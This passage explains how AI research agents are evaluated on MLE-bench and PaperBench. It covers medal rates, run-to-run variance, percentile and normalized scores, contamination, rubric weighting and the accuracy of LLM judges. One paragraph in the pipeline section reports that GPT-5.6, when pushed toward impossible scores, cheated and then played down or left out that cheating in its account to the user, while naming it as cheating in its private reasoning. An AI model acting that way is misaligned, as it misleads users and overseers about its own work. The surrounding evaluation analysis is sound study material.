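Pro² Agent has the highest any-medal rate, but MLEvolve and MARS+ won more golds. ML-Master 2.0 and MARS have nearly the same any-medal rate, though MARS won gold far more often. The agents ran on different models and hardware, so the table compares whole set-ups.

*EurekAgent* (2026) uses seven of the Lite competitions. Two versions of an agent called Famou-Agent have the same medal rate on them, 71.4%, but the newer version won more golds and the older one beat the median human team more often.

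Chen and colleagues leave out entries that used feedback from the test set. One of these, Disarray, reached 77.8% on the public leaderboard in February 2026 and is marked there as having used leaked test labels. The benchmark's developers know of such leaks in several competitions but have postponed fixing them until a second version, because changing the tasks now would make new entries incomparable with existing ones. They also plan to archive and replace the current leaderboard.

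### Why one run is not enough

Agents' results vary from run to run, so the benchmark's makers advise running each evaluation at least three times with different random seeds and reporting the mean and its standard error. If an agent wins medals in 50, 53 and 56 of the 75 competitions in three full runs, its medal rates are 66.7%, 70.7% and 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 2.3 points, so the agent scores 70.7 ± 2.3%.

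This standard error covers only random variation between runs on the same 75 competitions. The choice of competitions adds uncertainty to any claim about Kaggle-style problems in general. If the 75 were a random sample, a medal rate of 70.7% would have a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points from that choice alone.

Three runs can also give a misleadingly small standard error. One version of Famou-Agent won medals in five of the 15 hardest competitions in each run, so the leaderboard shows 33.33 ± 0.00%, although a fourth run could produce a different score.

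Pro² Agent was run only once at each time limit, so some of its gain from 53 to 57 medals with the extra 24 hours may be luck. *Praxist* (2026) also reports single runs over all 75 competitions and warns that they give no estimate of the variance.

Some papers count the competitions in which at least one of several runs won a medal. If an agent won medals in *c* of *n* runs at a competition, the chance that a random choice of *k* of those runs includes a success is

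1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Two successes in 16 runs give 0.125 for one attempt and 0.77 for eight. Chan and colleagues average this over the competitions. With eight attempts, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% to 34.1%.

The agent in *ScienceFlow* gained much less from repeated runs. It won medals in 70.2% of its runs, and it won at least one medal across three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%). If every run had independently had a 70.2% chance of a medal, that share would have been 97%, so the agent evidently wins medals in the same competitions almost every time.

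### Percentile rank and normalized scores

The main alternative to medals is percentile rank. With *N* teams and rank *R*, where 1 is best, the formula in *AIRA_2* is

100 × (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1).

It rewards every place gained, so a small change in score near a cut-off can't turn full credit into none.

The choice can change which agent comes first. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a program will print without running it. They used it to help AIDE choose between candidate programs, and tested several ways of doing so on 17 Lite competitions with three runs each. In "Pairwise", a language model compares the candidates two at a time, and "Fusion" merges them into a new program.

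| Agent | Golds in 51 runs | Any medal | Invalid submissions | Mean percentile rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIDE alone | 6 | 11 | 11 | 36.9 |
| AIDE with Pairwise | 8 | 14 | 4 | 42.8 |
| AIDE with Fusion | 3 | 11 | 2 | 47.2 |

Pairwise leads on medals and Fusion on percentile rank. AIDE alone ties with Fusion on medals and has twice as many golds, but trails Fusion by ten points on percentile rank. Fusion does well on percentile rank because its valid submissions without a gold medal average the 46th percentile, against the 36th for Pairwise. A difference of three medals in 51 runs could be luck, but the any-medal rate also misses a lot of information here, because in nine of the 17 competitions none of the agents that Ko and colleagues compared won a medal.

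A single easy competition can greatly affect medal counts. One of the 17 competitions, on detecting insults in online comments, had only 50 teams and accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals that Ko and colleagues counted across six agents.

In a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, a tiny difference in score can separate gold from no medal. The competition scores submissions by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a model that ranks every positive example above every negative one. Of the 1,221 teams, 150 had a perfect 1.0. Bronze goes to the top 122, so all three medals require a perfect score, and a submission gets either gold or no medal. A submission with an AUC of 0.99996 wins no medal and is at the 87.7th percentile.

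Percentile rank has a related weakness, because a small gain in accuracy can raise an agent's rank sharply where human scores are close together. In a competition on converting written English to its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that 96.4% accuracy ranks at the 6th percentile and 99.0% at the 47th.

Normalized scores measure distance on the competition's own scale instead of rank, as RE-Bench does between its two solutions. In one analysis, Chan and colleagues set zero at the score of each competition's example submission and one at the gold cut-off. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses a "do-nothing" score as the low point. For AUC this is 0.5, and for a competition on extracting phrases from tweets it is the score for returning every tweet unchanged. Normalized between AUCs of 0.5 and 1, the cactus submission would score 0.9999.

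Upgini, a maker of data-science tools, runs a version of the MLE-bench leaderboard that covers only tasks with tabular data. It uses the same runs as the original but ranks agents by normalized score instead of medals. This gives credit to submissions that narrowly miss a medal, but a large improvement over a very low score can count for more than the small improvement needed to reach a medal.

Chen and colleagues measure the distance to bronze:

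(bronze cut-off − result) / |bronze cut-off − human median|,

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid dividing by zero. A result at the median scores 1, one at the bronze cut-off scores 0, and anything better is negative. On the Lite competitions, the first complete programs from Pro² Agent averaged −0.57 and those from MARS 0.96. The average needs care, because 42% of Pro² Agent's first programs won no medal even though their average is on the medal side of the line.

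OpenAI has itself moved away from medals. Its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex (2025) still gives the share of 30 MLE-bench competitions in which the model reached bronze. The GPT-5.6 system card (2026) replaces this with MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 problems that drops saturated tasks and adds competitions from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI generates a collection of strong solutions by giving models extra compute at test time, then reports each new solution's percentile rank among them. A score of 50 therefore means that the agent matched the median AI solution in that collection, and has no direct human equivalent.

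### How fair is the comparison with people?

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the published training data, usually a tenth of it, and checked that the example submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. Still, some of the new sets are very small. A leaf identification competition now has 99 test examples instead of 594, and one on kidney images has three. If the leaf competition measured accuracy, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of 3.0 points on 99 leaves and 1.2 points on 594. With so few examples, an agent near a medal cut-off can easily land on the wrong side of it. Taking test examples from the training data also leaves agents with less to train on than the human teams had.

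The human teams had more time, often weeks or months. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, its any-medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. In many competitions, human teams could also upload up to five files a day and see a public score for each, while MLE-bench agents have only their own validation data. The revised benchmark reduces this difference by allowing up to three scored submissions.

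Agents can use newer tools than the original competitors had. A competition from 2013 predates most of the pretrained models agents can now download, so a routine solution today might have won it at the time. Agents can also carry over lessons from earlier work, as experienced Kaggle competitors do. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), one agent won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions when it started fresh and 77.3% after several phases of building skills.

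These differences have opposing effects, and nobody has measured the net result. In a 2025 conference talk, Chan and colleagues said that the comparison with human baselines is not like for like. A medal is best read as a fixed level of accuracy that few human teams reached at the time, and it doesn't show that the agent would beat the same teams today.

### Contamination

The competitions and many winning solutions are public, so a model may have seen both in training. If so, its medals would partly reflect memory. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-4's base model, given the first few rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset about the *Titanic*, could reproduce the next several.

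They looked for signs of this in three ways. First, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the average probability it gave to each token in the competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. Second, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. GPT-4o's any-medal rate was about the same with the rewritten descriptions (8.4%) as with the originals (8.5%). Third, they compared medal-winning code with up to 50 popular public notebooks per competition and found no submission above their 60% similarity threshold.

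The rewriting test is limited because the new description of a chemistry competition keeps the name of the quantity to predict and the original list of data files, so a model that had memorized the competition could still recognize it. The code comparison cannot detect an agent that borrows a winner's strategy but writes its own code. The first two tests also cover only GPT-4o, and newer models have had more opportunity to train on the solutions.

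Chan and colleagues found that agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could the greater difficulty of many recent competitions. Results on other tasks are just as hard to interpret. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE and two other agents known from MLE-bench on medical-imaging challenges, where most submissions ranked at the 0th percentile. They attribute the failures to gaps in medical knowledge and engineering, which could explain the low rankings even if the agents' success on MLE-bench did not depend on memorized Kaggle solutions.

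Leaked answers are easier to prove. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, one data field reveals the outcome. Ko and colleagues graded 18 submissions to this competition, and 14 won medals, but none won gold. The agents probably missed the leak, since using it would have given them a perfect score.

### The pipeline behind the predictions

The grading program receives only the predictions, so the quality of the code has no effect on the score. A short, documented script can earn the same medal as one that averages 40 models and runs on only one machine. Someone who needs only the predictions can use either, but someone who has to retrain the model every month would spend far more time repairing the 40-model script.

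One common mistake is mixing validation examples into the training data, which makes the agent's own accuracy estimate too high but doesn't inflate its score on the hidden test answers. A medal is therefore good evidence that the pipeline predicts well on new data of the same kind, unless the competition's files leak those answers.

A medal is weaker evidence that the agent followed the rules, which forbid writing the predictions by hand or looking up solutions. Chan and colleagues used a language model to check the logs of medal-winning runs. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's winning submissions as handwritten, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm. Newer models may need closer checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card summarizes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model machine learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. The model often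 played down or left out its cheating when it described its solution to the user, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning.

Even an agent that writes a good pipeline without cheating does only part of a research project. Chan and colleagues point out that Kaggle competitions come with clean data, a clear problem and a fixed measure of success, whereas in real AI research, people often have to work these out themselves. The comparison leaves out the hours a person spends on that work.

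A missing medal is also a poor guide to whether a model would be useful outside the competition. The cactus classifier with an AUC of 0.99996 counts as a failure, but a conservation group looking for cacti in aerial photographs would have almost no reason to prefer one of the 150 entries with perfect scores.

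## PaperBench: adding up a tree of requirements

PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, requires an agent to replicate a published machine learning paper by writing the code from scratch, running the experiments and getting results that agree with the paper's. It gives credit for the code and experiments themselves, unlike MLE-bench, whose grading program receives only a table of predictions.

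The benchmark consists of 20 Spotlight and Oral papers, the two categories of highlighted work at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues left out papers whose experiments needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4 or new data from human participants. The sample therefore excludes the large training runs of AI companies. They also needed an author's help with each paper, and 20 of the 42 authors they contacted agreed.

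### The task

The agent gets the paper and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clarify details and rule some parts out of scope. It doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out what needs replicating. It may browse the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or at other people's replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and gave 10 of their 646 runs a score of zero.

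The submission is a code repository with a script called reproduce.sh, which has to run all the experiments. After the agent finishes, the benchmark's software copies the repository to a fresh machine with one GPU and runs the script there. This separates results that the code produces from numbers the agent saved in a file while working.

Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for this run, but the agents' scripts took only 5.5 minutes on average. Few machine learning experiments finish that quickly, so most of these submissions probably ran only a small part of the work in the paper they were meant to replicate.

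### Writing the rubrics

Each rubric is a tree whose root is a statement such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced". The branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails these final requirements, called *leaf items*. In the rubric for a reinforcement learning paper, one leaf item requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into one of 32 bins.

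The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaf items in all. The shortest, for a paper on generative models, has 69, and the longest, for a paper on training neural networks to solve differential equations, has 1,963.

Writing the rubrics took more time than any other part of the project. Two research engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it several times, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several more rounds. Each rubric and its addendum took many tens of hours. At 50 hours each, 20 rubrics would take one person about half a year full-time. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train others to write good rubrics. The models they tried, such as o1, were very good at summarizing papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

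An author's approval makes a rubric less likely to contain mistakes about the paper, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions would be just as valid. A different version could give the same submission a different score.

### Code, execution and results

Every leaf item is one of three types. *Code Development* items require the source code to implement something correctly. *Execution* items require a particular step to have happened when reproduce.sh ran. *Result Match* items require the output to agree with a particular finding in the paper.

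One of the 20 papers is about predicting which examples a language model will get wrong after further training. A Code Development item in its rubric requires code that generates a model's predictions on a dataset and grades them. An Execution item requires the script to have evaluated one version of the forecasting method on every model and dataset in a table and recorded the scores. A Result Match item requires those scores to show that the method gets worse without one of its components.

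The judge sees different evidence for each type:

| Item type | Evidence shown to the judge | Leaf items |
|---|---|---:|
| Code Development | Documentation, source code, reproduce.sh | 3,674 |
| Execution | Documentation, source code, reproduce.sh, log of the fresh run | 4,076 |
| Result Match | Documentation, reproduce.sh, log and output files of the fresh run | 566 |

A submission without a reproduce.sh script fails every Execution and Result Match item.

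Result Match items alone would be enough to test replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit. They also considered using only Code Development items, which would work in principle because fully correct code produces the right results when run, but nobody can be sure that a large program is correct just by reading it.

### From leaf items to a Replication Score

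A leaf item scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The score of any requirement higher up is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

The score at the root is the *Replication Score*, and the benchmark's main result is the average Replication Score over the 20 papers.

Applying the formula at each level of the tree makes a leaf item's effective weight in the final score the product of the shares along the path from the root. If a top-level branch has weight 3 and the weights of that branch and its siblings total 5, its share is 3/5. A leaf item with a quarter of the weight inside that branch then has an effective weight of 3/5 × 1/4, or 15%.

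The weights are meant to reflect how important a requirement is, regardless of difficulty. The number of leaf items in a branch doesn't affect how much the branch counts. If a rubric has two equally weighted branches, one with a single leaf item and the other with 1,000 equally weighted leaf items, the single item is worth 50% of the score and each of the others 0.05%. In the rubric for the differential equations paper, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaf items are Execution items, but that alone doesn't determine how much of the score depends on execution.

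Each paper counts equally in the benchmark's average score, so a leaf item in the shortest rubric is worth, on average, 28 times as much as one in the longest.

### One finished experiment or two unfinished ones

Suppose a paper has two equally weighted experiments. In each, writing the code and running it have weight 1 apiece, and matching the result has weight 2. Draft C replicates the first experiment completely and leaves out the second. In Draft D, the code for both experiments passes inspection and runs, but neither result matches the paper's.

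| Leaf item | Effective weight | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Experiment 1: code | 12.5% | Pass | Pass |
| Experiment 1: execution | 12.5% | Pass | Pass |
| Experiment 1: result | 25% | Pass | Fail |
| Experiment 2: code | 12.5% | Fail | Pass |
| Experiment 2: execution | 12.5% | Fail | Pass |
| Experiment 2: result | 25% | Fail | Fail |
| Replication Score | | 50% | 50% |

Drafts C and D tie because of the weight on results. If that weight is *r*, Draft D scores 2/(2 + *r*), while Draft C scores 50% for any *r*. Draft D would score 67% if results had weight 1 and 25% if they had weight 6.

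A researcher's choice between the drafts depends mostly on why Draft D's results are wrong. Suppose each experiment takes 20 hours from scratch and each draft takes two hours to review. Draft C needs another 20 hours for the missing experiment, so it saves 18 of the 40 hours that both experiments would take. If one bad setting made both of Draft D's results wrong, finding it and rerunning the experiments might take five hours, so the draft would save 33 hours. But if the researcher searches for 10 hours, finds nothing and starts again, starting from Draft D takes 12 hours longer than starting without a draft.

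With these numbers, Draft D is better only if the chance of an easy fix is above two thirds. A researcher can't determine that chance from the score. Draft C is also safer for anyone who needs only one of the experiments, for example to compare with a new method.

Draft D could be more valuable to someone checking whether the paper is right. If its code is correct, two results that don't match are evidence against the paper. The rubric gives no credit for this, because it scores against the published results as if they were correct.

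### Credit for steps that depend on a failed one

The judge grades each leaf item separately, so a submission can earn credit for a step even if an earlier step it depends on failed. Suppose an agent leaves out the new component that a paper introduces. The Code Development item fails, but the experiment still runs and records its accuracy, so the Execution item may pass. If the paper's finding is that accuracy is higher on one dataset than on another, and this also holds without the new component, the Result Match item passes too. With the weights above, the submission gets 75% of the credit for an experiment that never tested the paper's method.

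A careful judge might fail the Execution item, since it can read the source code. It is less likely to notice the problem when grading Result Match items, because it doesn't see the source code for those. The standard for these items is also meant to be lenient. The task instructions, partly reproduced in *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, require the agent's results to match only the general trends of the original, within a reasonable margin of error.

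Later items in a branch of a PaperBench rubric depend on earlier ones, but the tree doesn't specify which ones. Starace and colleagues were aware of this and suggested that future rubrics could include a graph of these dependencies.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, work out such a scheme for rubrics in general. Their method, GEAR, links each item to its prerequisites and reduces its credit when they fail. If *pᵢ* is the judge's grade for item *i*, between 0 and 1, the adjusted grade is approximately

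*qᵢ* = *pᵢ* × Π[*qⱼ* + (1 − *qⱼ*)*λⱼᵢ*],

where the product runs over the prerequisites *j* of item *i*. The factor *λⱼᵢ* is the share of the credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. They set it to 0 for conditions that determine whether an item applies at all.

In the example above, the code fails, so its adjusted grade is 0. If correct code is a strong prerequisite for running the experiment, the Execution item's grade drops from 1 to 0.2. If the run is also a strong prerequisite for the result, the Result Match item's grade becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36. The experiment's score then falls from 75% to (0 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.36)/4, or 23%.

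Oddly, the result keeps more credit than the run it depends on. The formula treats the run as having a 20% chance of being sound and discounts the result only for the other 80%, so the penalty shrinks along a chain of dependent items. Linking the result directly to the code as well would prevent this and lower the experiment's score to about 9%, so the scores depend on which links the graph contains.

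A simpler rule, hard gating, gives an item no credit if its prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues compared the rules by training two small language models with rubric scores as rewards, then testing them on medical, writing and legal tasks. The model based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with plain weighted sums, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR. The other model showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues argue that hard gating is brittle because judges make mistakes, and one wrongly failed prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it.

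They did not try GEAR on PaperBench, where each graph would need links between dozens or hundreds of leaf items. GEAR also wouldn't separate Draft C from Draft D, because the items that Draft D fails come at the end of each experiment and nothing depends on them, so Draft D would keep its 50%.

### The scores of 2025

Starace and colleagues broke down the first PaperBench results, now mainly of historical interest, by item type, which shows where partial credit came from. They used two kinds of agent software. BasicAgent lets the model end the task before time runs out, while IterativeAgent makes it keep working until then and tells it to take one small step at a time.

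With BasicAgent and a 12-hour limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. With IterativeAgent, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%. Starace and colleagues suspect that IterativeAgent's prompts suit OpenAI's models better.

To get a human baseline, PaperBench recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants could use AI assistants. On the three papers for which an attempt reached 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

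| Attempt | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Replication Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The o1 agent scored 24.4% without matching any results. Almost all of its credit was for code that looked correct to the judge, but hardly any of that code produced the required runs. A researcher would have had to do most of the debugging and all of the checking against the paper.

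These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the code items count. If they carry a share *x* of the weight, o1's score must lie between 43.3*x* and 43.3*x* + 4.5(1 − *x*). o1 scored 24.4, so *x* is between 51% and 56%. This is approximate because the weights differ from paper to paper, but an agent that wrote perfect code and never ran it would probably score a little over 50%.

Even the best human attempts matched few results, so a low score after two days of work doesn't mean that a person can't replicate the paper. The comparison with o1 also somewhat favored people, since it used the best of three human attempts but the average of o1's runs. Early on, o1 was ahead, but it made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours.

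That pattern may not hold for current models. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the tests in which agents beat experts over short periods but lost over long ones used agents from 2024 and 2025. It found no later results for those tests.

### Code-Dev, the cheaper version

Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt at a PaperBench paper with o1 cost $400, plus $66 for grading by SimpleJudge, their LLM judge. To reduce the cost, they also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the Code Development items. It skips the fresh run of the agent's code, so the agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

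On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.48 for o1, which means that differences in one account for about 23% of the variance in the other. The best-fitting line was

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05.

For a Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line gives 24.5%. But the line describes one model from 2024, and a newer model that is better at running its code could score well above it.

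### Scores since 2025

Results from 2026 look very different depending on the version of the benchmark:

| Model and agent software | Version | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| o1, IterativeAgent (2025) | Full | o3-mini | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, IterativeAgent | Full | GPT-5.4 | 20.6% |
| GLM-5, IterativeAgent | Full | GPT-5.4 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Full | GPT-5.4 | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, CLEAR | Full | GPT-5.4 | 29.9% |
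| GLM-5, AiScientist | Full | GPT-5.4 | 33.7% |
| o1, IterativeAgent (2025) | Code-Dev | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, BasicAgent | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, BasicAgent | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, BasicAgent | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, BasicAgent | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |

Most of the full results come from *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its system, AiScientist, divides the work among several specialized agents that share notes, plans and logs through files. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) added a system that turns the paper into a detailed specification before writing any code. It scored slightly lower than AiScientist but cost $7.91 per paper, against $12.20.

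The Code-Dev results from 2026 come from the model card that Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published in August. Its table labels the benchmark "PaperBench" and specifies Code-Dev only in a footnote. An article about the model's release by The Decoder, a news site, reports the 93 as a PaperBench score without mentioning Code-Dev, so a reader could conclude that the model can replicate nearly everything in these papers.

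OpenAI used another version, with ten papers, in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Scores on this version are not directly comparable with averages over all 20 papers.

The missing Execution and Result Match items explain only part of the gap between the two groups of scores. If code items carry between 51% and 56% of the weight, GPT-5.5, which scored 29.5%, passed at most about 58% of them, even if it earned nothing for execution or results. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90.5% of them in Code-Dev. GPT-5.6 Sol is a later model, and an agent that doesn't have to run experiments can spend all its time on the code. Claude Opus 4.6 may also be a more lenient judge than GPT-5.4.

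Differences between judges could also hide some of the progress on the full benchmark. GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are much newer than o1 but scored lower with IterativeAgent. GPT-5.4 may be a stricter judge than o3-mini, or the prompts may suit o1 better.

Small differences within the table also need careful interpretation. AiScientist with GLM-5 beat Codex with GPT-5.5 by 4.3 percentage points on average and did better on 14 of the 20 papers. If the papers were a random sample, that lead would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Scores on individual papers vary far more, with Codex scoring 57.1% on one and 1.5% on another. Repeating the evaluation would help, but Chen and colleagues put the cost of grading all 20 papers once at about $832.

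None of the results on the full benchmark are for the strongest current models. If Qwen3.8-Max's code earned the same grades there as on Code-Dev, it would score around 50% even with no credit for running the code or reproducing results. Some of that score could come from memorization, because the original code for almost all of the papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have affected the models of early 2025, but warned that it could inflate the scores of later ones.

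Some evidence suggests that current agents can also match a paper's results when they have more time. In an Alibaba demonstration described by The Decoder, Qwen3.8-Max received a paper on selecting training data for reasoning models and no starting code. Over about five days, it wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics benchmark. The agent had about ten times PaperBench's original limit of 12 hours, while the full scores in the table come from runs of at most 24 hours. But this was one paper that the model's developer chose to present, so it is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

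## How accurate PaperBench's automated judge is

An average PaperBench rubric has 416 leaf items. If each item took the upper limit of 15 minutes, an expert would need 104 hours to grade one submission. In early experiments by Starace and colleagues, grading one submission took tens of hours.

PaperBench's published results cover 646 runs. Grading them all by hand would have taken about four years of full-time work, even at 12 hours per submission, the lower figure the paper uses for cost estimates. PaperBench therefore introduces an LLM judge, SimpleJudge, and a set of human-graded submissions, JudgeEval, to test it.

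### How SimpleJudge grades an item

SimpleJudge grades each leaf item separately. It first selects the files that count as evidence for the item's type. For Result Match items, it keeps output files only if they changed after reproduce.sh started and are plain text that could hold tables of results, which excludes plots saved as images.

If the remaining files fit into the judge model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the model gets all of them. Otherwise, it gets a list of file names and ranks them by relevance to the item. SimpleJudge then adds the top ten files in that order, stopping early if the window fills up.

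The model reads these files together with the paper, the authors' clarifications and the rubric item. For some papers, it also gets reference information that the agent never sees. According to PaperBench's main text, the model also gets the full rubric, but the prompt in the appendix includes only some of the items before the current one in the tree.

The model then describes what a correct solution should look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a score of 0 or 1, with reasons. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from this text.

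The judge is told to grade strictly and to count anything missing as a failure. It is also told that it has all of the submission's files, but for large submissions it may see only ten. If the code for an item is in a file with an uninformative name, the judge can fail correct work without having read it. Judges with longer context windows should make this mistake less often.

Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 per item, because each item's prompt includes the paper and the files.

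### What JudgeEval found

JudgeEval consists of partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a separate development set. Some replications started from scratch and others from the original authors' code. Even the original code wouldn't earn full marks, because it lacks a reproduce.sh script and is often incomplete or buggy. Starace and colleagues graded every leaf item by hand and treated those grades as the correct answers.

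The table shows how well SimpleJudge matched them with different models, averaged over the papers.

| Judge model | Cost per paper | F1 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
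| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because it did almost as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost, and called it "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge". With an accuracy of 0.83, it still gets about one grade in six wrong, or about 71 on a rubric of average length.

The judges were not equally good at all three types of item:

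| Judge model | F1, Code Development | F1, Execution | F1, Result Match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini was least accurate as a judge on Code Development items, which makes sense because comparing a table of numbers with the paper is easier than deciding whether a long program is correct. Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for following progress on these items. But the items carry roughly half of the weight in the full benchmark and all of it in Code-Dev, and they account for nearly all of the credit in the published scores of 2025 agents.

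The 0.94 for Result Match probably comes from a small sample. PaperBench averages 28 Result Match items per paper, so five typical rubrics would have about 140.

### From item errors to a total score

If the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on heavily and lightly weighted items, a submission's expected score is

expected score = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share),

where the *true share* is the weighted share of leaf items that an expert would pass.

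Suppose the judge has a recall of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.17. A submission that should score 10% gets 0.083 + 0.153, or 23.6%. One that should score 50% gets 50%, and one that should score 90% gets 76.4%. The judge therefore overrates weak submissions and underrates strong ones. It also shrinks differences between scores to 66% of their true size (0.83 − 0.17), so a 10-point improvement appears as 6.6 points.

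JudgeEval's published averages are not enough to calculate these two rates. With precision and recall both at 0.83, the false-positive rate is 0.04 on a submission where the expert passes 20% of the items, 0.17 where the expert passes half, and 0.68 where the expert passes 80%. The averages combine five papers, and the share of items passed may differ widely among them.

The averages may also hide whether a judge is generally lenient or strict. Many evaluations report recall as the average of the share of passes and the share of fails that the judge gets right. If JudgeEval does this too, all three judges in the table below would have a published recall of 0.83.

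| True score | Balanced judge (recall 0.83, false positives 0.17) | Lenient judge (0.93, 0.27) | Strict judge (0.73, 0.07) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 23.6% | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 86.4% | 66.4% |

The judge can have wrongly passed only a small share of the items that weak submissions failed, because those submissions received low scores in PaperBench. With a false-positive rate of 0.17, an empty repository would be expected to score 17%, but o3-mini, when tested as an agent with BasicAgent, scored 2.6%, and GPT-4o scored 4.1%. These scores are low partly because submissions without a reproduce.sh script automatically fail two of the three item types, but the two agents also scored only 5.1% and 7.7% on the code items.

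The false-positive rate on these early submissions is probably low because missing code is easy to notice. A subtle mistake in a complete program, like the data leak in Draft B, is much harder to spot. Current agents write programs that are far more complete than GPT-4o's were, so the low rate may not apply to them.

High scores similarly limit how often a judge can be failing correct work. If a judge wrongly failed 17% of correct items, even a perfect submission would be expected to score only 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave Qwen3.8-Max 93.0% on Code-Dev, so the judge can't be failing correct code that often, though it could still be passing a lot of incorrect code.

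### Errors that don't average out

If the judge's mistakes are independent, they largely cancel out across the hundreds of items graded per paper. For example, if each of 416 equally weighted items has a 17% chance of a wrong grade, these mistakes give the total score a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points.

But many items in a rubric concern the same piece of code or the same passage of the paper, so one misunderstanding can affect the judge's grades on all of them. If the items come in groups of 20 that the judge gets right or wrong together, the standard error rises to 8.2 points. Adding more items doesn't reduce the error caused by consistent leniency.

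SimpleJudge can give different grades to the same submission, and averaging several gradings reduces that variation. But if the judge misreads an equation in the paper the same way every time, the average will contain the same mistake. The standard errors that Starace and colleagues report, such as the 0.7 in o1's score of 24.4 ± 0.7%, come from differences between three runs. They reflect random variation in both the agent's work and the judge's grading, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

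### What JudgeEval leaves untested

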